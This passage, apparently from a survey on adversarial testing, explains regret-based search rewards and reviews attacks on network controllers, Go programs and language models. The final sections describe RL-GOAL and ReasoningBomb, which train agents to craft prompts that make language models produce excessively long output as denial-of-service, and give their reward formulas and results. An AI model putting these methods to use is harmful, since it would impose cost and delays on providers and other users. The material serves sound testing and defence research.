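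A reward for likelihood also doesn't distinguish avoidable failures from unavoidable ones, and in the streaming example it led the search to the outage. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* reports that, in practice, the method tends to find failures that no car could have avoided and to find the same types of failure repeatedly.

### Paying only for avoidable failures

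Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, ran into the problem of unsolvable inputs while trying to train better agents. They wanted one agent to build mazes that would teach another to navigate. If they rewarded the builder whenever the learner failed, the builder could earn its reward by walling off the goal, and the learner would learn nothing from a maze it couldn't solve.

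Their method, PAIRED, adds a third agent. The learner is the protagonist, and a second maze-solver, the antagonist, is on the builder's side. The builder's reward is

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

In a maze with no route to the goal, both solvers score 0, and so does the builder. The builder earns points only from a maze that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist cannot. If faster solutions score higher, the builder gains most from the easiest maze of this kind. This is useful in testing too, because a failure on an easy task is harder to excuse.

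Dennis and colleagues connect this to the long-standing question in decision theory of how to choose when nobody knows the probabilities. The maximin rule, proposed by Abraham Wald, picks the policy whose worst outcome is best. If one possible maze has no solution, every policy has the same worst outcome there, so the rule cannot distinguish a good policy from a useless one. Leonard Savage's rule, minimax regret, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Every policy has zero regret in the impossible maze, so that maze doesn't affect the choice. Dennis and colleagues proved that this rule chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, as long as such a policy exists and every success is worth clearly more than any failure.

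Experiments by Dennis and colleagues agree with the argument. After training, they tested the solvers on human-designed mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs. On one called Labyrinth, solvers trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against a builder rewarded for raw failure and none for those trained on random mazes. On a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. In another experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once they stopped limiting the adversary's strength, the one rewarded for raw failure drove the robot's score to zero for the rest of training. These results are good evidence that rewarding an adversary for raw failure is a poor way to train an agent, but only indirect evidence about testing, where the target stays fixed and the goal is a list of faults.

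A tester who uses regret has to replace the unknown u*(x) with the score of a real system, and the choice of system affects what the search can find. PAIRED trains an antagonist to provide this score. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) uses the best of several established methods. Lee and colleagues have a differential version of their search that runs a new system and an old one on the same random numbers, rewarding the agent when the new system fails and penalising it when the old one does. This helps a developer check whether an update has introduced new faults, but a failure that both systems share earns no net bonus, and two language models trained on similar data may well share their worst failures.

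The comparison can also show regret where there is none. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues let each solver try a maze several times, then subtract the protagonist's average from the antagonist's best result. Suppose both solve a maze half the time and each gets four tries. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, or about 0.94, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The builder earns about 0.44 on average, although the solvers are equally good. A tester can check for this by rerunning both systems on the inputs found and comparing their averages.

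### Expected failure and the worst case

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, the average over everything the agent doesn't control. Suppose one prompt always produces a failure of severity 0.6, and another produces a failure of severity 1, the maximum, but only one time in ten, because the target's answers vary at random. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the first prompt, even though a tester looking for the worst possible answer would want the second.

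The tester can change this balance by scoring each prompt on the worst of several answers. Over nine attempts, the second prompt produces its severe failure at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 0.61, which is just above the first prompt's reliable 0.6. The tester can also raise the severity to a power before using it as the reward. With a fifth power, 0.6 becomes 0.078 and 1 stays at 1, so the second prompt has the higher average reward, at 0.1. Either change makes the reward noisier, and the first also requires running the target several times per prompt.

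Lee and colleagues avoid the difficulty because their agent chooses the random numbers that drive the simulation. The same choices always lead to the same result, so there is no randomness to average over. They also record the best path seen so far, since the search may find it in a random trial and never find it again. Any search can easily keep such a record, and it can preserve a rare failure that the trained agent has learned to ignore. However, someone testing a language model through its public interface usually can't set the random numbers, and has to repeat a prompt to learn how often it works.

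The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst input the search finds. If an agent gets the streaming program's score down to 30, the program's worst score is 30 or less. The result doesn't show how much lower the score could go, because the agent may have settled on a fairly bad input and stopped exploring.

A search that finds nothing gives even less information. For the 82 aircraft encounters where the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was reachable or the search had missed one. With random testing, if 3,000 independent draws from normal use produce no failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. A search agent's attempts don't support this calculation, because they are neither independent nor typical of normal use.

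Corso and colleagues describe a partial remedy called importance sampling, which weights each failure by its probability in normal use divided by its probability in the search. Failures that the search produces unusually often therefore count for less. Suppose an input occurs once in 1,000 normal uses and the agent produces it in half of its attempts. Each failure on that input then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. If 50 of 100 attempts produce the input and fail, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/100, or 1 in 1,000, which matches how often the input occurs in normal use. The estimate is sound only if the search has some chance of producing every possible failure. An agent that has learned to repeat one kind of failure may stop trying others, and the estimate then leaves those out.

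The 2026 textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks, then turns to formal methods that calculate which states a system can reach. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a talk at the JuliaCon programming conference, applied all three methods to a pair of aircraft on a collision course. If the reachable states include no collision, the system is provably safe within the model and its assumed limits on sensor error. But Corso and colleagues note that neural networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for formal verification, which leaves testing as the main option for language models.

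### Load testers, safety testers and attackers

The right reward depends on who is searching.

| | Load tester | Safety tester | Malicious attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | The point at which service becomes unacceptable, and what causes it | Many different failures that the developer can fix | One failure that works reliably and pays off |
| Inputs | Demand that real users could plausibly create | Anything that users or attackers could send | Anything the attacker can afford and get past the defences |
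| Use of a find | Speed up the software or buy more capacity | Repair or retrain the target, add a safeguard or delay release | Exploit it, and keep it secret while it works |

Some of these people care about unavoidable failures. A load tester may want to know that an online shop fails at 10,000 users even if no better software could cope on the same servers, because the owner can buy more servers. An attacker who wants to interrupt a video service would cause the outage in scenario A even though a perfect program would also have scored almost nothing. Raw loss minus the cost of the attack is close to what that attacker wants to maximize. Regret is more useful to the developer of the streaming program, who can only repair the program.

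When somebody chooses inputs on purpose, an input's probability in normal use is a poor guide to how often it will occur. Scenario B occurs once in 10,000 ordinary sessions, but an attacker who learns the pattern of interruptions may be able to produce it at will. If its probability rises to 1, probability times regret goes from 0.006 to 60. Weighting by normal use therefore suits accidents, such as slow frames or misread sensors, but would hide most deliberate attacks on a language model. A string of characters that no ordinary user would type has almost no weight under p(x), yet one person can publish it for thousands of others to copy.

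The usual training method maximises expected reward, which favours inputs that cause a failure every time. This suits an attacker, who needs only one. A safety tester has more use for a varied list of failures, but optimisation-based methods tend to converge on a single one, such as the most extreme or the most likely, according to *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024). Changing the reward from raw loss to regret doesn't fix this by itself, because an agent can repeat one high-regret input as easily as one that causes an outage. A safety tester has to reward variety separately or run the search again after each repair.

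## Experiments that degrade learned controllers and game players

Networking researchers have trained search agents against programs that were also trained by reinforcement learning. These experiments are the most direct test of whether a degradation reward also finds failures in learned systems. Although the targets are neural networks, researchers can still measure their performance in megabits and milliseconds.

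Most of the targets do congestion control, which means deciding how fast to send data over a network. The sender can't see the network's capacity and only learns which packets of data arrived and how long they took. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets queue up inside the network for longer and longer, until the queue overflows and drops some of them. Many controllers adjust the congestion window, a limit on how much data can be in transit at once.

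Other targets manage adaptive video streaming. A video player downloads a film in short chunks, each available at several qualities, and the controller picks the quality of the next chunk. It goes by recent download speeds and by how much video the player has in reserve. If it aims too high, the reserve runs out and the picture freezes. Pensieve, a learned streaming controller, gets this score for each chunk:

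bitrate − 4.3 × seconds frozen − change in bitrate,

with bitrates in megabits per second (Mbps). Suppose the last chunk had a bitrate of 1.85. Moving up to 2.85 and freezing for half a second scores 2.85 − 2.15 − 1 = −0.3, while staying at 1.85 without freezing scores 1.85.

Learned controllers often beat hand-written ones on average but can still perform badly in some cases. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found in *GENET* that learned controllers that did better on average still did worse than hand-written rules in a substantial fraction of test environments.

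The use of reinforcement learning to search for such cases began with *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019). The paper's agent generates network conditions in which a given protocol does badly although it could have done well. The researchers applied it to video streaming and congestion control, and used the results to make learned protocols more robust. According to Xia and colleagues, who reimplemented the method, the agent's reward is the gap in performance between the target protocol and an optimal policy, minus a penalty for abrupt changes in bandwidth. Later researchers have repeatedly compared performance with what was achievable and limited unrealistic conditions.

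### Hostile bandwidth for learned and hand-written controllers

In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of adversary against learned and hand-written congestion controllers. The learned ones are Orca, in which a neural network periodically adjusts the congestion window of a conventional controller, and Canopy, which builds on Orca and adds formal verification to the training. The controllers ran as real code on an emulator that sends actual packets over an artificial link.

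In one set of tests, the adversary falsifies the shortest round-trip time recorded for a packet, a measurement that the controller relies on. In the other set, it changes the link's bandwidth, which makes the conditions hard but leaves the controller's measurements accurate.

Chen and colleagues first rewarded the agent with the negative of the score that Orca and Canopy learn from, which combines throughput, lost packets and delay. The results were hard to compare because the agent hurt different controllers in different ways. It hurt Orca and Canopy mainly by lengthening their delays, but it hurt two hand-written controllers, BBR and Vegas, by making them use less of the bandwidth, which also shortened their delays because sending less shortens queues. BBR and Vegas may therefore have struck a different balance between throughput and delay, rather than simply performing worse.

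The revised reward at each step is

−U − α if the recent queuing delay is below its normal level, and −U otherwise,

where U is the share of the available bandwidth that the target uses and α is a fixed penalty. To avoid the penalty, the agent has to make the target waste capacity while its packets wait at least as long as usual. Load testers can run into the same problem when a system can trade one measure of performance for another.

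In the tests with false measurements, errors of up to 5% had little effect on any controller except BBR, which lost 4.5 percentage points of utilisation. With errors of up to 50%, Canopy lost 2.6 points, Orca 7.7, Vegas 10.6 and BBR 14.7. Vegas's average delay fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.74 milliseconds, so the reward didn't fully exclude the trade-off between utilisation and delay. Chen and colleagues use these tests to diagnose what each controller depends on, because a real attacker would have to tamper with measurements inside the sender.

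Changing the bandwidth is more realistic, but only if the changes are limited. When the agent could choose any value from 1 to 96 Mbps, it learned to flip between the extremes from one step to the next, which no controller could follow. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the average change between consecutive steps at 48 Mbps over a sliding window. This limit is still loose, because bandwidth can cross the whole range roughly every second step without exceeding it.

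For each of six controllers, researchers trained a separate adversary and kept the bandwidth trace that most degraded that controller's performance. They then tested every controller on all six traces. For comparison, they averaged each controller's utilisation over ten random traces within the same limits.

| Controller | Random traces | Trace from its own adversary | Worst of the six traces | Largest loss, in points |
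|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 12 |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 7 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 17 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 18 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% | 19 |
| LP | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 30 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers are more robust, and the largest losses support this conclusion. The results are less clear on traces from each controller's own adversary, where Cubic lost 7.7 points, less than Orca's 10.1, and LP lost 10.2, about the same as Orca. Cubic and LP fall far behind only on traces that agents had developed against other controllers.

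In four of the six cases, the most damaging trace came from an adversary trained against a different target. An agent trained against Vegas found a trace that lowered Cubic's performance by 11 points more than the trace from the agent trained against Cubic. For LP, the difference was 19 points. A tester who wants the worst case should therefore try every trace on every target, which takes little extra work once the traces exist.

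The losses may also be overstated, because they come from comparing an average over ten random traces with a single trace chosen as the worst. Choosing the worst of the ten random traces would have produced some loss without any training.

LP, a low-priority controller meant to give way to other traffic, lost the most. In the trace made for it, bandwidth repeatedly rises to a peak and falls. LP adapts too slowly to each fall, so the leftover queue grows a little with every cycle. Eventually the delay crosses LP's threshold for early congestion and LP cuts its window sharply, sometimes just as bandwidth is returning. It then rebuilds the window slowly and often hits the threshold again before it has caught up. Orca used 93% of the bandwidth on the same trace.

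Chen and colleagues suggest that the learned controllers are more robust because they follow changes in bandwidth more quickly. They also found that the learned controllers adjust less smoothly than the hand-written ones. On one trace, the windows of Orca and Canopy changed about seven times as much from step to step as those of Illinois, the most variable of the hand-written controllers.

Finally, they continued Orca's training, choosing a hostile trace a fifth of the time. On the trace from Orca's own adversary, utilisation rose from 85.49% to 91.66% and delay fell from 61.5 to 57.8 milliseconds. Utilisation on the random traces and on two ordinary test sets changed by about one point or less, although delay on one of the ordinary sets rose by almost half, from 14.2 to 21.0 milliseconds. The gain is useful, but it applies to a trace designed against the old Orca, and an adversary trained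 against the new one might find other weaknesses.

### Comparing the target with a reference

A random trace is a rough standard of comparison, because it doesn't show how well any controller could have done on the hostile one. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, instead run a reference protocol under the same conditions as the target. For a measure such as throughput, the search maximises

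(reference's result − target's result) / the larger of the two.

The score is 0.8 if the reference achieves 50 Mbps and the target 10 Mbps, but 0 if the link is so poor that both achieve 1 Mbps. Ahmed and colleagues chose this measure so that the adversary would gain nothing by cutting off the network.

Their targets were hand-written protocols, mostly from the Linux kernel. They compared 17 of these in every pairing of target and reference, under two weightings of throughput and delay, and found conditions where the target did worse than the reference in 448 of 544 cases. When they weighted throughput and delay equally, only 6 of the 16 possible references exposed a large weakness in BBR.

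The search also found a bug in the Linux kernel by keeping the network's delay high for about a second and then cutting it abruptly, so that later packets overtook earlier ones. The sender treated a late packet as lost and resent it. The receiver mishandled the duplicate and kept requesting data it already had, until BBR stopped sending and waited for a timeout. A tester working from a list of typical networks would be unlikely to try this sequence of delays.

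Ahmed and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for this search instead of reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent picks the next bandwidth while the protocols are running, so the target and the reference must stay synchronized. Small timing differences kept putting them out of sync, and the agent then learned from stale or mismatched information. The genetic algorithm generates a whole bandwidth trace in advance, runs it, and creates new traces from the ones that scored best. With an hour for each search, it scored 23% higher on average than random generation.

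In any search with noisy measurements, the highest of several hundred scores is likely to be partly luck. When they reran the winning conditions, the score was usually well below the original. They now reserve the last tenth of the time for rerunning the best 25 candidates and eliminating the weaker ones round by round. This improved the final result by 26% compared with keeping the highest score.

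### Searching for avoidable losses in learned controllers

Hè and colleagues use reinforcement learning to search for conditions where a learned controller has high regret. Their system, ReGuard, solves two nested problems. The outer problem is to find the scenario, a sequence of network conditions, with the highest regret. The inner problem is to work out the best result achievable in each scenario the search tries.

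ReGuard estimates this best result by running several established hand-written methods on the same scenario and taking the highest score. For Sage, a learned congestion controller, this portfolio consists of BBR, Cubic and NewReno. One step of the search then works as follows:

1. The search agent observes the network and chooses the link's bandwidth for the next interval, and in some set-ups its delay and packet loss too.
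2. Sage and the three hand-written controllers each run on a separate copy of the link, and ReGuard applies the change to all four copies at the same moment.
3. The agent's reward is the best hand-written controller's score minus Sage's.

Ahmed and colleagues gave up on reinforcement learning because it was difficult to keep the copies synchronized. Hè and colleagues extended the emulator to handle synchronization, and they discard any step in which the copies are out of sync.

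A portfolio is useful because different methods do well in different conditions. BBR may be the best reference in one scenario and Cubic in another, and the search always compares Sage with the better one. The measured regret is also a lower bound on Sage's worst regret. If BBR scores 40 points more than Sage in some scenario, Sage's worst regret is at least 40, because the best possible controller would do at least as well as BBR.

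Hè and colleagues also proved how far the true worst case can lie above the result. Let R(e) be the true regret in scenario e, let e* be the worst scenario, and let ẽ be the one that the search returns. Then

R(ẽ) ≥ R(e*) − ε − δ(e*).

The proof assumes that a worst scenario e* exists, that all scores are finite, that the search falls short of the highest measurable regret by at most ε, and that the reference falls short of the best possible score in e* by at most δ(e*). The true regret at ẽ is at least the measured regret there, which is within ε of the measured regret at e*. The measured regret at e* is within δ(e*) of the true regret at e*. If the search measures a regret of 40, with ε = 10 and δ(e*) = 5, the true maximum lies between 40 and 55.

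A tester can rely only on the lower limit. The upper limit requires a value for ε, and Hè and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that any particular learning algorithm comes close to the maximum. CCLab's searches for the traces that would hurt Cubic and LP most fell short by at least 11 and 19 points. An agent's shortfall can therefore be large even when its training appears to have finished.

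### What the search for regret found

Hè and colleagues tested three learned controllers: Sage, Pensieve and Park, which assigns incoming jobs to ten servers of different speeds. They summarise the result as a performance loss of 43–64% relative to what was achievable, where the two figures are the averages for Park and Sage. They report Pensieve's gap as a logarithm.

| Average gap to the reference | Sage | Park | Pensieve (logarithm) |
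|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard's scenarios | 63.8% | 43.5% | 4.84 |
| Best other search | 40.7% (random) | 7.1% (Gilad and colleagues' method) | 4.00 (random) |
| Ordinary conditions | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.09 |

Park has the clearest fault. When a few large jobs were followed by a stream of small ones, Park sent 97% of the smallest jobs to slow servers. Across all of ReGuard's scenarios, at least one fast server was idle at 98% of Park's decisions, yet Park sent 76% of jobs to a single slow server, compared with 6% under ordinary workloads. A simple rule that picks the server expected to finish the job soonest sent most jobs to the fast servers, so the developer can also see a better choice.

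Sage reacts too strongly to sudden drops in bandwidth and then recovers too slowly. In one scenario, the link fell from 150 to 5 Mbps and Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11. Sage took more than nine seconds to regain half its earlier window, while BBR took a twentieth of a second. In another scenario, with plenty of bandwidth but occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% below BBR's. CCLab found that Orca and Canopy were robust because they adjusted quickly, so the three learned controllers don't share one typical weakness.

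Pensieve's result needs more caution. The ratios Hè and colleagues report show that the logarithm is base 10, so a gap of 4.84 is about 69,000 points. At 4.3 points per second of freezing, that equals about four and a half extra hours of freezing in one short video. In the most extreme mismatch, Pensieve chose the highest quality and the reference chose the lowest while the link carried 0.001 Mbps. At that speed, four seconds of video take almost five hours to download at the highest quality and 20 minutes at the lowest, both longer than any viewer would wait.

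Regret rules out scenarios that are equally bad for every controller, but not those in which every controller fails and one scores lower than the others. This can easily happen when the score has no lower limit. A tester could cap the penalty for freezing or exclude network links too slow for even the lowest video quality. ReGuard allows such links to be excluded, because the operator can restrict the scenarios the agent may choose.

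Pensieve's reference also has an unfair advantage. ReGuard computes it by trying every combination of the six quality levels over the next few chunks, using the bandwidth that the link will actually have, rather than by running a portfolio of hand-written methods. Pensieve doesn't have that information when it chooses a quality level, so some of its regret is unavoidable for any real controller. Sage's references don't have this advantage because they use no more information about the future than Sage does.

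### How ReGuard compares with earlier adversaries

Hè and colleagues compared ReGuard with random search, GENET, Gilad and colleagues' method, and Indago, which trains a model to predict failures. GENET uses the gap to a single hand-written method to choose training environments and was not designed to find the worst case. ReGuard's scenarios had the largest gaps for all three controllers, but its agent is trained to maximise the gap, so the comparison favours it.

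Random search was the strongest competing method on both Sage and Pensieve. On Pensieve it reached 4.00, while the other three methods stayed between 1.19 and 1.29, barely above the result under ordinary conditions. The range a method is allowed to search can matter as much as how well it learns. Hè and colleagues let random search use the full range of every network variable, which probably explains much of its success, since very low bandwidth makes each wrong choice far more harmful.

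AdvNet, by Ahmed and colleagues, maximises the gap between the controller's performance and a reference. Hè and colleagues wrongly say that it minimises the controller's raw reward, which they say often leads to outages in which no policy could succeed. Ahmed and colleagues reject raw performance for the same reason. Hè and colleagues also say that the method of Gilad and colleagues minimises raw reward. That description doesn't fit well either, since Gilad and colleagues set out to find conditions where good performance was feasible, and both Ahmed and colleagues and Xia and colleagues describe the method as measuring the distance from an optimum.

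ReGuard also differs from AdvNet in that it takes the best of several references in each scenario, searches with reinforcement learning, and targets learned controllers. The comparison did not include AdvNet, so nobody has shown which of the two finds larger avoidable losses.

### Repairing a controller with rules

The reference also helps repair the controller, because its actions show what the controller could have done instead. ReGuard compares their actions step by step in scenarios with high regret and labels each risky state with a correction. For Sage, the correction is to back off or push harder. If the comparison is unclear, the label is to leave the controller alone.

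A rule-learning program then turns these examples into short conditions on what the controller can observe. One rule for Pensieve keeps the bitrate below 0.75 Mbps when the reserve of video and a recent download speed are both in the lowest tenth of their normal range, a recent chunk took unusually long to arrive, and the next chunk is large. The neural network doesn't change, and it makes every decision that no rule covers.

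The first set of rules removed 79–85% of the gap on ReGuard's scenarios and 19–36% of the small gap under ordinary conditions. Retraining the networks on hard scenarios instead increased the ordinary gap, by up to 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and about fifteen times for Sage. Retraining Orca in CCLab did little harm to ordinary utilisation, so retraining doesn't always make ordinary performance much worse.

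The rules worked less well on some scenarios from other searches. On Indago's, they removed only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's.

Hè and colleagues then ran the search again on the repaired controllers, which is a much harder test than replaying old scenarios. They added the new failures to the examples, learned new rules, and repeated the process. Over three rounds, the gap the search could find fell from 63.8% to 3.8% for Sage and from 33.5% to 2.4% for Park. Pensieve's fell from about 69,000 points to about 17, close to the 12 it has under ordinary conditions. This is good evidence that the rules fixed general weaknesses. The evidence would be stronger if a different kind of search had also failed to find new weaknesses, because an agent can miss the same ones each time.

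### When the target is the opposing player

RELINE searched for slow frames, so it targeted the game's software. In a two-player game, the search agent can instead target the other player, with a reward for winning.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and Wild (2019) tested whether an attacker in contests between simulated humanoid robots could make a trained victim fail just by moving its own body. The victims had learned through self-play, competing against versions of themselves, which should have prepared them for many opponents. Earlier attacks had instead altered what a trained network observed, for instance by changing the pixels of an image.

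The adversaries won reliably without learning to play well. Some collapsed on the ground in odd positions, and the victims fell over or missed the goal even though the adversaries barely opposed them. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the victim, the victim did much better. It could still do the task, but the unfamiliar sight of its opponent had disrupted it.

Go was a harder target because the best programs already played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest programs, and the adversary won more than 97% of games. It let KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it. The same attack worked on other Go programs, and a strong human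 player could learn it and win without a computer's help.

An earlier attack by the same group depended on the scoring rules. The adversary passed when it was ahead under a literal reading of the computer rules, and KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have treated many of the adversary's remaining stones as captured and given KataGo the win, but the computer rules counted those stones.

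KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and others tested that defence and two more: training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring attack.

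The network controllers that ReGuard repaired did better when attacked again. One likely reason is that each scenario had a simple method that worked, and the rules only had to move the controller towards it. KataGo had no such fallback, because no hand-written program plays Go anywhere near as well. The Go results also suggest that CCLab's retrained Orca, which improved on an old trace, may not show the same improvement on traces found by a new search.

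In all these experiments, a program calculated the score, much as a timer supplied RELINE's. An emulator can count the packets that arrive and the seconds a video stays frozen, and a short program can determine who has won at Go. The search agent therefore had no judge to mislead, and a developer could rerun a failure to check it. But people still had to decide what to count, and the agents exploited those decisions. Pensieve's adversary could score on links too slow for any video because the penalty for freezing had no limit, and the first attack on KataGo won games that a human referee would have awarded to KataGo.

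## Experiments that make language models slow and costly

A program can also score a language model without a judge, by counting how much text the model writes. Researchers have trained search agents to maximize this count, much as Tufano and colleagues trained theirs to find slow frames. The reward is almost the same, with text length in place of rendering time.

### Why long answers cost more

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs its network once to produce each token, which it then adds to the text so far. It stops when it produces a marker that ends the text or reaches a limit set by the operator. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the amount of computation as linear in the number of tokens written, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes ten times as many runs as one of 1,000. Each run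 also gets somewhat slower as the text grows, because the model has more earlier tokens to take into account.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can be much longer than the answer. Providers often hide them from users but still charge application developers for them. The updated version of *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) lists a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models. At that price, 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning cost $2.70. A subscriber who pays a flat fee doesn't notice this cost because the provider bears it. Other users may also have to wait while the hardware is busy.

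The search for inputs that slow down neural networks began with *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). A sponge example is an input of ordinary size that takes an unusually large amount of time or energy to process. Shumailov and colleagues found them with a genetic algorithm, which started with random inputs, measured the time or energy each one took, and made the next generation by combining and altering the tenth that took the most. The algorithm used this measurement as a degradation reward, but it didn't train an agent.

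The search often raised language models' energy use and response time by a factor of about 30. Shumailov and colleagues also tried it on Microsoft's live Azure translator, where inputs of 50 characters raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

Random text sometimes used much more energy than natural text too. On one English-to-German translator, random strings took about 1.5 times as much energy as natural sentences, while sponge examples took 28 times as much. But on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, random strings took 13.5 times as much energy and sponge examples 26.6 times, so the search only about doubled the energy that random strings used.

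Shumailov and colleagues found that time was a noisier measure than energy. The times they measured on Azure included network delays, and they suspected that the service cached recent translations and returned them almost instantly for repeated inputs. Counting tokens avoids these problems because the count doesn't depend on how busy the machine is. The count still varies between runs because a model's output is usually partly random.

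### Training an agent to prolong the text

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent called RL-GOAL, a small neural network that adds up to 64 tokens, one at a time, to the start of a text. The target language model then continues the text, and the agent receives its reward once the model has stopped.

The reward depends mainly on how the length of the continuation, L, compares with a goal length, g, of at least 8,192 tokens. Below half the goal, the agent gets a penalty that grows with the shortfall. From half the goal upwards it gets a bonus, which reaches its maximum when the continuation is as long as the goal. With the initial weights, the full reward is

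R = 0.9 b(L/g) + 0.1 v − 0.05 e − 0.05 log(1 + min(q, 100)),

where b is this length bonus or penalty, e penalises a continuation that ends well before the goal, and q is a rough statistic based on how many different tokens the continuation contains. The term v is meant to score whether the prompt is valid, but in practice it is 1 for every prompt. The agent therefore earns nearly all of its reward for length, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the text makes sense.

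Manu and colleagues define the over-generation factor as the length of the continuation divided by the target's context window, the amount of text it is designed to handle at once. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, has a window of 4,096 tokens, so a continuation of 8,192 tokens has a factor of 2. The tests limited continuations to 16,384 tokens, so the maximum factor for Phi-3-mini was 4. The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each target.

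| Target | Average factor without RL-GOAL | Average factor with RL-GOAL | Trials at factor 2 or more, without | Trials at factor 2 or more, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 7.8% | 64.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The agent trained only against Llama-2-7B, so its results on the other three models show how well the attack transfers. The attack worked better on Phi-3 than on Llama-2-7B. Phi-3 reached the output limit in 46% of trials, and its average running time rose from 49 to 220 seconds. Llama-2-13B-chat never reached the limit. Manu and colleagues tested only models that are small by current standards.

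They also built an evolutionary search similar to the one for sponge examples. On Phi-3, it averaged a factor of 1.39 and reached a factor of 2 in 25.2% of trials, while RL-GOAL averaged 2.70 and reached a factor of 2 in 64.3%. However, the evolutionary search could use only 3 to 7 tokens, while RL-GOAL could use 64, and the two tests used different settings for how the target picks its words. RL-GOAL's inputs produced longer text, but the differences in setup make it unclear how much of the gap is due to reinforcement learning.

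On Phi-3, the evolutionary search did better than two simple baselines: prompts that openly asked for endless text, which averaged 0.96, and a few random words, which averaged 0.51. On Llama-2-7B, the search reached a factor of 2 in 4.5% of trials, and random words did so in 4.6%. On DeepSeek-Coder, random words had a slightly higher average than the search, 0.50 against 0.49. These figures, which come from Manu and colleagues' own paper, don't support its statement that the search beat every baseline on every target.

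The most useful baseline for RL-GOAL is an untrained agent that picks its tokens at random. Comparing the two agents shows that learning mattered mainly for the longest outputs. On Llama-2-7B, 12.8% of continuations filled the context window without any added text, 64.2% with random tokens, and 88.2% with the trained agent, so most of the increase required no learning. However, only 3.4% of continuations reached twice the context window with random tokens, barely more than the 3.1% without added text, compared with 36.0% with the trained agent.

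### When success slows down the search

RELINE took about ten times as long to train as the play-only agent because it had to measure the game's performance. Finding slow frames added little to the measurement time, since even a very slow frame takes a fraction of a second. But an agent rewarded for making a language model give long answers has to wait for each answer to finish, so its training slows down as it improves.

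In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on seven prompts of increasing strength. The time for each answer grew from 23 to 191 seconds. If an agent learns from groups of eight attempts and each attempt takes 191 seconds, one group needs about 25 minutes of the target model's running time.

RL-GOAL uses the true length of the target's answer as its reward and caps that length, at first at 2,048 tokens. The cap rose by 2,048 every 5,000 episodes until it reached 16,384. Because a cap also limits the time per measurement, this suggests that Liu, Wang and colleagues go too far when they argue that a practical attack needs a reward that takes the same time to compute however long the answer would be. Still, Manu and colleagues describe the training as expensive and give this as their reason for training against only one target. A tester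 could also split the work among several machines, which was not possible with RELINE's timings.

ReasoningBomb replaces the measurement with a prediction:

1. The researchers run a varied set of prompts through a target to the end and record how long the reasoning is.
2. For each prompt, they also record the target's internal state just after it has read the prompt and before it has written anything. A small neural network learns to predict the logarithm of the reasoning length from this state.
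3. They freeze the predictor and use its output as the reward while they train the search agent.

This is a surrogate reward, meaning a stand-in that is faster to compute than the quantity the tester cares about. The target only has to process each prompt, not generate an answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the reward takes about 0.2 milliseconds per prompt to compute. That figure probably covers only the small network, since a model with 32 billion parameters needs longer than that just to process a prompt. But the computing time doesn't grow as the agent improves.

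The search agent is itself a reasoning model, trained with GRPO to write short puzzles in groups of eight. Its reward for a puzzle is

R = (predicted log length − μ)/σ + w(1 − s),

where μ and σ are constants that put the prediction on a convenient scale, s is the puzzle's average similarity to the other seven in its group, and w sets how much variety counts. Puzzles over the length limit earn nothing. Without the variety term, the agent ended up writing almost the same puzzle every time.

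### How good the prediction is

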